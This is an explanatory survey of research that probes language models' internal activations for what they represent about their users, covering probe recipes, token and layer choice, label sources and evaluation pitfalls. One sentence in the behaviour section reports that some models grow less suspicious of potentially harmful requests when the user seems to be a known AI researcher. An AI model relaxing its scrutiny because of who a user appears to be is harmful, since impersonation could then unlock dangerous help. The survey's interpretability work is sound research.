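# Probing language models for what they represent about the user

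## What a model's picture of its user is, and what a linear probe measures

Chatbots often tailor their answers to the user, sometimes based on facts the user never stated. The language model behind a chatbot computes many thousands of numbers as it processes a conversation, and researchers search those numbers for information about the user, such as age, expertise, mood, and intent. Their main tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a trait of the user from the model's internal numbers.

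*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model quotes the rate against the euro, though the user named no country and no currency other than the dollar. This is an illustration, not a measured result, but the paper points to two signs that such answers rest on an inference about the user. First, the model's other replies fit the same guess. Asked for "the capital", for instance, it answers Paris. Second, a different cue changes the replies. If the user had mentioned Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, they would have assumed Japan.

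A language model's *user model* is its internal representation of the user at a given point in the conversation. A *cue* is anything in the conversation that states or implies a trait of the user.

### What behaviour shows, and where it stops

The simplest way to find out what a model can infer about people is to ask it. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 research post from the MATS training programme for AI safety, did this with gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model. The post used essays that users of the dating site OKCupid had written in 2012, about 300 words per person. It asked the model a question after each essay, such as whether the writer was male or female, and recorded the probability the model gave to each possible answer. It compared these probabilities with a baseline that ignored the essay and returned the proportions in the population. The Brier score in the table measures the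 squared error of the probabilities, from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

| Trait | Baseline accuracy | gpt-3.5-turbo accuracy | Baseline Brier | gpt-3.5-turbo Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Education | 55.6% | 79% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Age (30 or under, over 30) | 53.2% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% | 0.29 | 0.42 |

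The model predicted gender, education and ethnicity far better than the baseline. For age, its accuracy was also far better than the baseline's, but its Brier score was not. For sexual orientation, it did much worse than the baseline. Two checks support the gender result. Removing profiles with explicitly gendered words lowered accuracy only from 90% to 88%, so the model was picking up subtler cues. Accuracy was still 80% on student essays too recent for the model to have seen in training, even though the essays were on set topics and not about their authors.

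*User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, reports that newer models go further and can identify some individual authors from writing style alone. It also finds that when the user seems to be a recognised AI researcher, models including Claude Sonnet 5 can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and report lower confidence about their own behaviour, though the effects vary by model and by person.

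None of this shows what happens inside the model. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difficulty in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* with the question "What colour is a football?" A user who spells it "color" probably writes American English and wants the answer "brown", while one who spells it "colour" probably means the black and white ball. In their causal graph, the question affects two hidden intermediate variables, its meaning and the user's inferred background, and both affect the answer. The ideal test would change the inferred background inside the model and keep the meaning fixed. Jin and colleagues judged that interpretability research could not yet locate the background inside a language model, so they rewrote each question in the style of another background, kept its meaning, and compared the two answers.

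A difference between the answers shows that style matters. It shows that an inferred background produced the effect only if the graph is right to leave out a direct arrow from spelling to answer. American spelling tends to appear in American texts, where footballs are brown, so a model could go straight from the spelling to "brown" without representing any person. The Eiffel Tower case has the same problem, because the words "Eiffel Tower" make French topics, including the euro, more likely in the text that follows. Consistent answers across many different questions make a separate shortcut for each one less plausible, but they don't rule it out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that two models with identical inputs and outputs may perform radically different computations.

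Another weakness of asking directly is that the question "is the author male or female?" may cause the model to work out an answer it would never have computed in an ordinary conversation. *Language Models Model Us* itself treated an internal representation as likely, and left the search for one to interpretability tools.

### The numbers a probe reads

A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of processing steps, called *layers*, then revises each token's list based on the tokens before it. An *activation* is the list for one token at one layer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model that appears in several of these studies, has 28 layers and 3,072 numbers in each list.

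Each layer adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*, which probes of the user commonly read. An activation of 3,072 numbers is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. A *direction* is a vector in that space along which some property is supposed to vary, for instance from novice to expert.

For a trait with two values, a *linear probe* multiplies every number in the activation *h* by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

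score = *w* · *h* + *b*

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. The weights *w* define a direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. A trait with more than two values needs one set of weights for each value. Training adjusts only *w* and *b* and leaves the language model fixed.

The probe learns its weights from *training data*, which are conversations that the researcher already has the right labels for. With thousands of weights and perhaps a few hundred conversations, a probe can fit its training data by using coincidental patterns, so only its score on *held-out data*, conversations not used in training, is worth reporting.

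*Accuracy* is the share of held-out cases that the probe gets right, and it overstates a probe's ability when one answer is common. If 93 in 100 users share a label, a probe that always outputs that label scores 93% without detecting anything. *F1* guards against this by combining, for a given label, the share of the probe's positive calls that are correct and the share of true cases that it finds. *AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen user with the trait gets a higher score than a randomly chosen user without it, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

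Rare labels are a problem under any of these measures. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) covers 13 user attributes with a total of 44 possible values, but excludes 6 of those values from its evaluation of Llama-3.1-8B because the training data held too few examples of them.

### From word vectors to chatbots

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that earlier systems assigned to words, to find out which grammatical and semantic properties the lists encoded. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), a paper on image recognition, helped establish the current meaning of "probe". Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, which take readings without disturbing it. In ResNet-50,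 a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw image was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell almost continuously from layer to layer, to 31% at the last block they probed.

Later layers arrange the information about the photograph so that a weighted sum can extract it more easily, and a linear probe measures how accessible the information is in this way. The layers can't add information about the photograph, because each one computes its output from the layer before. This follows from the data processing inequality: if *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then *Z* carries no more information about *X* than *Y* does.

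Likewise, the text of a conversation already contains every cue about the user, and the activations add no facts about that person. The model contributes the knowledge that connects cues to traits, such as which country the Eiffel Tower is in, and a format that makes the traits easy to read off. But a good probe score is weaker evidence of a learned format than it seems, because simply mixing the input can improve the score. Alain and Bengio also probed a network for handwritten digits before any training, when its weights were still random, and found that the random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

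Probes for human traits came later. In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two families of pre-chatbot language models, encode the gender and age of a text's writer. They averaged the activations over each text's words and trained a probe on the results. For most datasets, they used 80% of the texts for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Their probe was a small two-layer neural network, so it could compute more of the answer itself than a linear probe could. They also used an information-theoretic measure, which showed the same trends.

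The probes' success depended heavily on the kind of writing. For gender, F1 was about 81% on Facebook posts by public figures and about 57% on posts by members of Congress, whose more formal prose contains fewer clues to the writer's gender. Information about these traits was spread more diffusely across the layers than information about grammar, and it was still increasing with more training text at 30 billion words, the largest amount tested.

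RoBERTa processes texts that have authors, but it has no user in the way a chatbot does. *Language Models Model Us* drew the same distinction and suggested that the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot probably creates a special role for the current user, so the model may infer things about the user that it wouldn't infer about authors in general. Researchers began applying the probes to chat models in 2024, starting with a Harvard group that built a dashboard to show people the chatbot's guesses about them. *What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, has since reported linear directions for the user's traits in the residual stream of several open-weight chatbots, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect.

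### Present, used, believed

A probe reading can support claims of quite different strength, and published definitions tend not to distinguish them, so it is safer to consider each claim separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the user model as the inferences a language model makes about the user during their interaction. Choi and colleagues look for features that correlate with a trait and also causally shape the responses.

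The weakest claim is that information about the user is **present** in the activations. In the Eiffel Tower case, this would mean that a probe can tell which users come from France in held-out conversations. The probe must at least beat chance, but that is weak evidence because probes can score well above chance even on random layers. A harder test is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the wording of the conversation. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) made that comparison for the published chatbot probes of age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and the wording-only classifier did almost as well. The published accuracies therefore cannot establish whether the language model has a user model.

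A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information to produce its output, because, as Belinkov points out, the researcher trains the probe after the model and separately from it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that probes could recover a property well above chance even when it was random noise with no bearing on the model's task.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) gives an example closer to chatbots, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. When users signed their messages with a man's or a woman's name, probes could weakly detect the name's gender, but the name had no effect on the model's outputs. Gender-associated phrasing was easy to detect and did change the outputs. Experiments like these can show that a model isn't using a piece of information without examining its internals. If changing the information never changes the answer, the model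 isn't using it for that answer, at least on the prompts tested.

To show that a model uses information through a particular direction, a researcher has to change the activations along that direction, by steering (adding to them) or ablation (removing the component that lies along it), and see how the answers change. If pushing the activations from "French" towards "Japanese" turns euros into yen and leaves unrelated answers unchanged, that is strong evidence that the model uses the direction. Such experiments don't always show that the model relies on what a probe finds. Belinkov describes one in which changing what the probe had found improved the model's handling of grammatical agreement, but another in which removing properties that probes detected with high accuracy did not necessarily harm the model's performance much.

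The strongest claim is that the model **believes** something about the user, and what that requires is partly disputed. At the least, the probe's reading should follow the model's guess even when the guess is wrong. Suppose a retired engineer writes like a teenager and the model guesses that she is a teenager. A probe that still reads "over sixty" may be an excellent detector of age, but it isn't measuring the model's guess. Researchers therefore need to know the guess independently of the probe. They can ask the model, which gives the *elicited belief*, or infer the guess from what the model's ordinary answers presuppose, which gives the *revealed belief*. For example, a model that recommends a dress for the user to wear to a wedding has presupposed that the user is a woman.

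What a model says about its user, how it acts on that information, and what its activations encode need not agree. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a forum post on Llama 3.2-3B, reports that the model encodes the user's age but is poor at acknowledging it or acting on it. "Belief" seems too strong a word for information the model has such trouble using. Choi and colleagues caution that even if a reading matches the model's answers, and intervening on it changes those answers as predicted, it need not be the model's "true" representation of the user, which may not be well-defined. They mostly set that question aside because they think a reading is enough for most purposes if it predicts the model's behaviour, including under a wide range of deliberate changes.

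## How a direction for a user trait is computed

To find a direction for a user trait, a researcher collects conversations that differ in the trait, picks a token and a layer, records each conversation's activation there, and fits a vector that separates the activations by trait. The researcher can then use the vector to score new conversations at the same token and layer.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) followed these steps with Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta, to build the Harvard dashboard described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They had no suitable real chats, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to generate chats between an assistant and a user of a stated kind, such as a man or an adolescent. This gave them 2,400 to 4,500 chats for each of four traits: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. After the user's last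 message, they added the start of a reply, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activation for its last token, a list of 5,120 numbers, at every layer. They then trained separate probes for each layer on 80% of the chats and tested them on the other 20%.

### Choosing the conversations

The choice of conversations limits what the direction can mean, because the calculation uses only the recorded activations and their labels. Ideally the groups would differ only in the trait. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to approximate this for concepts such as ambition. They took sentences from old books and had GPT-4o imitate the structure of each one twice, once with ambition and once without. In one pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, and Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see this.

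Matching removes only the differences that the researcher thought to match. The two sentences have nearly the same structure, but one speaker has a man's name and the other a woman's. This doesn't matter in a single pair, but if most of the ambitious speakers in the dataset were men, the direction would partly separate men from women.

The direction also has to represent a trait of the user. Many published concept vectors come from prompts with and without an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", so they represent a role for the model to play, not a trait of its user. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar ambiguity in vectors for trust between two colleagues, Katherine and Alice, by using one set of stories in which Katherine trusts Alice and another in which Alice trusts Katherine. Conversations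 for a user trait similarly need to distinguish the user from the people she mentions, since a user who asks about her grandfather's pension may be twenty herself.

### A worked example

The simplest recipe is the difference of class means. If *μ*₁ is the average activation for one group and *μ*₀ the average for the other, the direction is

*v* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀

Researchers usually divide *v* by its length to get a unit vector, so that its size doesn't affect the scores.

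Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Activations average (1, 3) for messages from novices and (3, 2) for messages from experts. Subtracting the novice average from the expert average gives (2, −1), which has length √5, or about 2.236. Dividing by this length gives the unit vector (0.894, −0.447). The table uses these two numbers as weights to score two activations.

| Activation | Calculation | Score |
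|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between the averages, (2, 2.5) | 0.894 × 2 − 0.447 × 2.5 | 0.671 |
| New message, (2.6, 2.1) | 0.894 × 2.6 − 0.447 × 2.1 | 1.386 |

The midpoint serves as the threshold. The new message scores above it, so the probe's reading is "expert".

Now suppose that every expert in the training set was asking about code and every novice was asking about something else. The averages, the vector and the scores are the same as before, but the vector now separates code from other topics as well as it separates experts from novices. The calculation doesn't show this, and neither do held-out messages from the same collection, because the experts in them are also asking about code. To detect the problem, the researcher would need messages that break the pattern, such as a beginner's first question about Python or a chef's question about sauces.

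### Other ways to fit the direction

The difference of means ignores how widely the activations in each group scatter around their average. Logistic regression takes the scatter into account. It chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* of a linear probe to minimise

−Σ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)] + λ‖*w*‖²

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if message *i* comes from an expert and 0 if it comes from a novice, and *p*ᵢ is the probe's probability that the message comes from an expert. The first part is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The second part penalizes large weights, and the researcher sets its strength, λ.

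In the worked example, suppose the first number has variance 4 within each group, the second has variance 0.25, and the two vary independently. If the scatter is bell-shaped, the penalty is negligible, and there is plenty of data, logistic regression in effect divides each part of the difference by its variance. This gives (2/4, −1/0.25), or (0.5, −4), which is (0.124, −0.992) as a unit vector. The probe now relies almost entirely on the second number because the first is much noisier.

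The choice of recipe can change a message's classification. A message at (1.5, 2.3) scores 0.313 on the difference of means, below the threshold of 0.671, so it counts as a novice's. On the logistic direction it scores −2.096, above that direction's midpoint score of −2.233, so it counts as an expert's. The recipes agree when the scatter is the same in every direction. With groups of equal size, the logistic direction also approaches the difference of means as the penalty grows.

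The penalty matters because each activation contains so many numbers. Chen and colleagues trained each probe on 1,920 to 3,600 chats, fewer than its 5,120 weights. With more weights than examples, infinitely many directions can generally fit the training labels perfectly, and the penalty picks one of them. The penalty also shrinks the weights, which pulls the probe's probabilities towards 50%. The percentages on a dashboard therefore depend partly on how the researcher set up the probe and don't directly measure the language model's confidence.

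Some traits have no natural opposite. A user's occupation might be any of hundreds, and a contrast between nurses and lawyers would give a direction that is as much about law as about nursing. One solution is to take the average activation for a concept *c* and subtract a baseline, the average over all the other concepts:

*v*(*c*) = *μ*(*c*) − average of *μ*(*k*) over all *k* other than *c*

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used a version of this method on Anthropic's Claude models. He gave each model the prompt "Tell me about {word}", recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for other random words. The subtraction removes what the prompts have in common, such as their format.

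The vector depends on which other concepts go into the baseline. Suppose the worked example had a third group, students, whose messages average (5, 4). The baseline for experts is then the average of (1, 3) and (5, 4), which is (3, 3.5), and the expert vector becomes (0, −1.5) instead of (2, −1). Reversing this vector doesn't give a direction for novices, and Lindsey notes that the negative of such a vector has no obvious meaning.

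A more elaborate recipe, the recursive feature machine, reached the news when a team from MIT and the University of California San Diego used it to search language models for 512 concepts. According to Neuroscience News' *Ghost in the Machine*, these included fears, moods and kinds of expertise. The coverage marked the publication of the team's paper in *Science*. An earlier version, *Aggregate and conquer* by Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), sets out the method:

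1. Fit a flexible curve *f* that predicts the label from the activation. For a new activation *h*, the prediction is a weighted sum over the training activations, *f*(*h*) = Σ *α*ᵢ *K*(*h*, *h*ᵢ), in which nearby examples count for more. The closeness of two activations is *K*(*h*, *h*ᵢ) = exp(−√((*h* − *h*ᵢ)ᵀ*M*(*h* − *h*ᵢ)) / *L*), where *L* sets how quickly an example's influence fades. The matrix *M* starts as the identity, which gives ordinary distance.
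2. At each training activation, compute the gradient ∇*f*, which measures how much the prediction changes when each number changes slightly. Replace *M* with the average of ∇*f*(*h*ᵢ)∇*f*(*h*ᵢ)ᵀ. Distances along directions that strongly affect the prediction now count for more.
3. Repeat both steps several times, then take the top eigenvector of *M*, which is the direction along which the prediction is most sensitive.

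An eigenvector can point either way, so the researcher still has to check which end goes with the concept.

This recipe can find a direction where the others fail. Suppose the activations for children, working-age adults and pensioners lie in that order along a line, and the researcher contrasts adults with the other two groups combined. The average for adults may nearly coincide with the average for the combined group, so the difference of means is close to zero. The curve *f* rises towards the adults and falls on the other side, so its gradients on the two sides point in opposite directions. But a gradient and its opposite contribute the same amount to *M*, so the top eigenvector lies along the age line. A single threshold on that line still couldn't pick out the adults, so the researcher would have to use a curve or a pair of thresholds for the final score.

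The advantage varies on ordinary detection tasks. Beaglehole and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to detect hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up. On one benchmark, the best single-layer logistic probe scored 92.8% and the best single-layer recursive feature machine scored 91.6%. When the team learned directions from question-answering and tested them on hallucinations in general, the recursive feature machine scored 82.0% and the logistic probe 71.0%. These tests didn't involve user traits, but they suggest that the choice of method can matter more on new kinds of conversation than on familiar data.

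### Which token to read

A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token of the user's message can carry information from the whole conversation so far. Researchers mostly use the activations at that token, the activations at the last token of an appended sentence, or an average over many tokens.

Chen and colleagues tried both single-token options and found that probes at the end of "I think the age of this user is", and the equivalent sentences for other traits, were two to three percentage points more accurate than probes at the end of the user's message. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used a similar sentence, "I think the demographic attribute of this user is", and added a class for users who had revealed nothing. Without that class, a probe must assign every user to some group, even a user who has only typed "hello".

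The appended sentence has the same weakness as asking the model directly, because the added words may cause the model to infer the trait. For example, the time it takes to boil an egg doesn't depend on the user's age, so a model answering that question may not estimate the age until it has to continue the sentence "I think the age of this user is". A high score at that point shows that the model can infer the user's age when prompted, which a researcher could have learned by asking it.

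That is fine for finding out what the model would guess, but showing that it had already represented the user's age while answering about the egg requires a reading from the conversation without the extra sentence. Chen and colleagues also found that the directions from the end of the user's message were better for steering. They suggest this is because these directions came from activations for the varied tasks users had asked for, rather than the single task of naming a trait.

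Even "the end of the user's message" is ambiguous, because chat software adds several tokens between the message and the reply, and their activations can differ a great deal. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) compared four of these tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, using the 512 concepts from the *Science* paper. The researchers computed vectors at each token, added them to the model's activations, and had GPT-4o judge whether the model's answers expressed the concept. The table gives the average success rate.

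| Recipe | Marker that opens the reply's header | The word "assistant" | Marker that closes the header | Newline after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 49.4% | 24.3% | 42.1% | 40.0% |
| Logistic regression | 55.1% | 26.8% | 44.6% | 41.5% |
| Recursive feature machine | 61.3% | 26.6% | 49.3% | 39.9% |

Switching between these recipes at the same token changed the average by at most 12 points, whereas switching tokens changed it by at least 25 points for every recipe. No token was best for everything. With the recursive feature machine, moving from the opening marker to the closing marker lowered success for fears from 74.5% to about 10% but raised it for moods from 72.5% to 99%.

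The original team used the closing marker, where about half the concepts could steer this model. This is a weaker result than the news coverage of "more than 500" concepts suggests, though that coverage also concerned larger models. These figures measure steering towards roles and moods, so they are only indirect evidence about the best place to read a user trait. But they show that a failure at one token doesn't mean the concept is missing from the model.

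Davarmanesh and colleagues improved the results by choosing, at each layer, the token with the most attention to the instruction. *Attention* is the mechanism by which a model brings information from earlier tokens into later ones. This change raised the recursive feature machine's average to 78.2%. They then replaced the yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention to the instruction, because an instruction to act afraid of snakes matters more for "What is your greatest fear?" than for "What color is the sky?" The average rose to 94.8%.

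Labels for user traits have the same problem, since some messages from a sixty-year-old contain strong cues to age and others contain none. The same solution is harder to apply here because the cues are usually scattered through the conversation rather than contained in one known instruction.

Averaging activations over tokens avoids having to pick a single token. In *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025) compared the average with the last token on essays by 120 service workers and 180 people responding to news stories. They used activations from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to predict the writers' own ratings of feelings such as distress. For a single essay, the two methods did about equally well, with correlations between predictions and ratings of 0.54 for the average and 0.52 for the last token. For a person's typical feelings,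 predicted from all of their essays together, the average did much better, at 0.53 against 0.32.

Soni and colleagues think that a single token may lose detail spread over the text, but they say they have no evidence for this. If an average over a chat includes the assistant's replies, the probe can pick up a trait from how the assistant has already responded to it, so the researcher may want to average over the user's words alone.

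### Which layer to read

Before the first layer, the activation for the last token contains no information about the words before it. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that probes at this point performed close to chance, as they had expected, while probes at every later layer of Llama-3-8B performed well above it. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy generally increased with depth, and took this as a sign that their probes were not just picking up the raw text. This is weak evidence, because Alain and Bengio showed with a random network that even untrained layers can make information easier for a probe to extract.

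There is no fixed rule for which layer will work best. Davarmanesh and colleagues used attention to the instruction to estimate where a concept is active. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, this attention was highest from about layer 5 to layer 20. In larger models, it was notably high in only a small share of the layers, mostly near the start in a 70-billion-parameter Llama and near the end in Qwen models. Lindsey tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could report a concept he had added to its activations, and got the best results about two-thirds of the way through the model.

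Researchers therefore often try every layer and report the best one. This biases the reported accuracy upwards, because the best layer's score is usually high partly by chance. Suppose 40 layers all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the researcher tests each one on 100 conversations. Each measured accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 40 would score about 80% on average. In practice, neighbouring layers have similar activations and the researcher tests them on the same conversations, so their errors tend to coincide and the bias is smaller.

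Chen and colleagues reported the best validation accuracy across layers in this way. Their model has 40 layers, and its best accuracy for gender was 94%, tested on 480 chats. The same calculation gives a bias of at most about two points, so choosing the best layer can't account for most of that score. The bias matters more when datasets are small or when the methods being compared have similar scores.

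The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of conversations and report its accuracy on another. Abdelwahab and colleagues' data split allows this, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for the final test. Another option is to report the average accuracy over all layers alongside the accuracy at the best layer, as *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) does.

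Researchers can also combine layers. Debnath and colleagues averaged their trust vectors over all 28 layers of the open model GPT-J-6B. This avoids having to choose a layer, but it assumes that a direction means roughly the same thing at every layer, and layers with larger activations have more influence on the average. Beaglehole and colleagues computed a separate score at each layer and trained a final predictor on all the scores. This raised the recursive feature machine's score on the hallucination benchmark from 91.6% with the best single layer to 93.8%. On a smaller benchmark with 50 test examples, the combined version scored lower than the best single layer, but the difference was within the margin of error.

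### One direction or several

A probe for a two-valued trait produces one direction by design, so finding one doesn't show that the trait has only one. Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each value of a trait, such as one that distinguishes "adolescent" from all other ages, which gave them four directions for age.

They also trained separate probes for "male" and "female", and suggested that this lets the dashboard represent a user as neither or as strongly both. That seems doubtful because, with only two values, both probes train on the same chats with the labels swapped. If both are fully trained with the same penalty, their weights are exact opposites and their probabilities always add up to 100%. To represent "neither", the researcher needs training examples of it, or an extra class like the one for users who have revealed nothing.

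Age is different because its groups have an order. If the four age groups lay along one straight line, a linear yes-or-no probe couldn't separate adolescents from both younger and older users, because its score can only rise or fall along the line. If such a probe succeeds, the activations must vary in at least one more dimension. For example, the groups might lie on a curve.

With the recursive feature machine, a researcher can represent a trait with several directions by keeping several top eigenvectors of *M* instead of one. Together they define a *subspace*, the set of all directions made by combining them, and researchers have begun to describe user personas this way. A simpler check, which works with any recipe, is to remove the component of every activation along the first direction and train a new probe on what remains. If the new probe still predicts the trait on held-out conversations,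 the first direction didn't contain all the information about it.

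## Labels: the user's real trait or the model's guess

A direction stands for whatever its training labels record, which may be the user's real trait or the model's guess about it. In the dashboard study by Chen and colleagues, one man, without mentioning his gender, asked the chatbot what to wear to a party. The chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the dashboard showed "female". The dashboard was wrong about his gender but seems to have matched the model's guess, since that guess would explain the dresses.

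Researchers have several sources of labels to choose from, and each one sets a different standard for a correct reading.

| Source of the label | A reading is correct if it matches |
|---|---|
| Role-played user | The trait that the researcher told a language model to act out |
| Self-description | The trait that the user states, as in "I am 16" |
| Stereotyped cue | The group that the researcher associates with a food, hobby or habit |
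| Survey answer | The trait that a real person reports |
| Elicited belief | The model's answer to a question about the user, right or wrong |
| Revealed belief | The trait that the model's ordinary answers presuppose, right or wrong |

Suppose a model talks to 50 men and 50 women, mistakes 20 of the women for men, and gets everyone else right. A probe that perfectly reproduces the model's guesses scores 100% against those guesses and 80% against the users' real genders. A probe that perfectly detects real gender scores 80% against the guesses and 100% against the real genders. The two probes give different answers only for the 20 misjudged women. In a dataset where the model guesses every user's gender correctly, both probes score 100% on both kinds of label, and the researcher can't tell which one she has.

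### Role-played users

Chen and colleagues did the founding study of this kind of probe, on Llama-2-Chat-13B. They took their labels from the instructions they gave the models that wrote the chats. For a male user, for example, they asked the model for a conversation that reflected his gender.

To check the labels, the researchers had GPT-4 classify the users from the text. They also asked Llama-2-Chat itself. When they asked in a user message, it refused to guess the user's gender in 88% of conversations, so they listed the options and had it complete a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is". The table shows how often each method matched the assigned label.

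| Trait | GPT-4 reading the text | Llama-2-Chat completing the sentence | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 88% | 60% | 98% |
| Gender | 93% | 86% | 94% |
| Education | not reported | 45% | 96% |
| Socioeconomic status | 95% | 77% | 97% |

The probe matched the age labels more often than GPT-4 did. Most of GPT-4's disagreements with the labels were between neighbouring groups, such as children and adolescents. Unlike GPT-4, the probe had trained on thousands of these chats, so it could learn how the models that wrote them portray a child and an adolescent. GPT-4 couldn't determine a user's education unless the user stated it, yet the probe scored 96%. Part of the probe's success probably comes from habits of the models that wrote the chats, which real users may not share. This fits the later finding that a classifier using only the wording does almost as well.

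The probe's output also often differs from what Llama-2-Chat would say. On the same 800 age conversations, the probe matched 98% of the labels and the completed sentence matched 60%, so the two must differ in at least 38% of conversations. Some of the completions were blank or read "not specified". Chen and colleagues think the middle layers often contain the right answer and the final layers override it, and they show an example involving the user's gender. But the probe could also be finding traces of the assigned label that the model never turned into a guess. The accuracies can't distinguish between these explanations, because they measure agreement with the assigned labels and not with anything the model did.

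### Readings of real people

Chen and colleagues then tried their gender probe on 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known from the tags beside their usernames. They put five of each person's comments into a message to the chatbot. Without retraining, the probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for men and for women) of 85%. The version that reads the end of the user's message reached only 70%. So the direction learned from role-played users carries over to real writers, with some loss of accuracy.

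The dashboard study tested the readings in live conversations. Nineteen people, 11 women and 8 men, asked the chatbot for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. The researchers compared the dashboard's readings with the age, gender and education each person reported. They left out socioeconomic status because they hadn't asked about it. After six turns, the readings were right 78% of the time on average.

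Despite that figure, the study gives little evidence that the readings distinguished one participant from another. All 19 participants had at least a college degree, and 17 were between 18 and 34. A dashboard that always displayed "adult", "college" and "female" would have been right at least 82% of the time across the whole group. This comparison is rough because some conversations ended before the sixth turn.

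Averaged over all turns, the readings were also less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%). Only six women had more than four turns, and the dashboard misread three of them as men. One had asked for camping ideas, another had said she enjoyed outdoor activities, and the third had said she didn't own any dresses. The dashboard also showed the lowest level of education for two of the three. Chen and colleagues caution that the sample is too small for firm conclusions.

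These wrong readings could be failures of the probe or wrong guesses by the model. Chen and colleagues report several cases where a reading was wrong about the person but still matched the chatbot's behaviour, as with the dresses, though they give no count. Participants could also see the dashboard while they read the replies, which makes a match easier to notice than a mismatch. A better test would ask people who hadn't seen the dashboard to judge what kind of user each reply was suited to.

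Larger collections of real chats come with survey answers. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used two of them. PRISM has 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the English part of the Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 conversations by 1,220 people in India and the United States. The researchers trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B at the last token of each conversation. In some later layers, nearly all the probes beat chance. But the best macro F1, which averages F1 over a trait's groups with equal weight, was only about 40% with all the groups included. It was about 70% when the probe chose between two groups of equal size.

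The drop from the results on role-played users is not surprising, because a role-played user is meant to display one trait. But one real person in PRISM asked how to open a portal to another dimension, which reveals little about the person's age or marital status. The dating profiles from which gpt-3.5-turbo guessed gender and education so well were also much more revealing, because people wrote them to describe themselves.

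Neplenbroek and colleagues also used Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to predict the PRISM users' traits. It did better than always naming the most common group for only two of the seven traits, gender (58.6% against 49.8%) and proficiency in English (70.4% against 58.9%). It did far worse for education (33.0% against 59.7%). It answered "male", "18–34 years old" and "native speaker" too often.

The researchers conclude that language models struggle to infer these traits from a single conversation. This is fair for users' real traits, but a low score against survey answers doesn't show that the model has no guess. For example, if a model assumes almost every user is a man, a probe trained on users' real genders will miss this because the model's guess hardly varies with the label.

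### Stated identities and stereotyped cues

In role-played chats, some users state the trait, but many only give hints that reflect the stereotypes of the model that wrote the chat. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández separated stated traits from hints by writing every user message from a template. They trained their probes only on introductions, in which the user either stated an age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, or just said hello and asked if they could ask some questions. Each trait had between 442 and 1,282 introductions.

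The probes reached 100% accuracy by the middle layers of all three models tested (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). This task is easy because the introduction contains the answer. The next six rounds of conversation were a more informative test. In them, the user mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some of them neutral, such as bread, and others stereotypes of a group, such as miso soup for Asian users.

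When users did not state their race but mentioned stereotypically Asian things, the probe on Gemma classified them as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when they mentioned neutral items. The corresponding figures for Llama were 24.6% and 0%. When users asked "What is my race?", or the equivalent for another trait, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Less direct requests could still elicit the stereotype. For example, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop when asked for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture.

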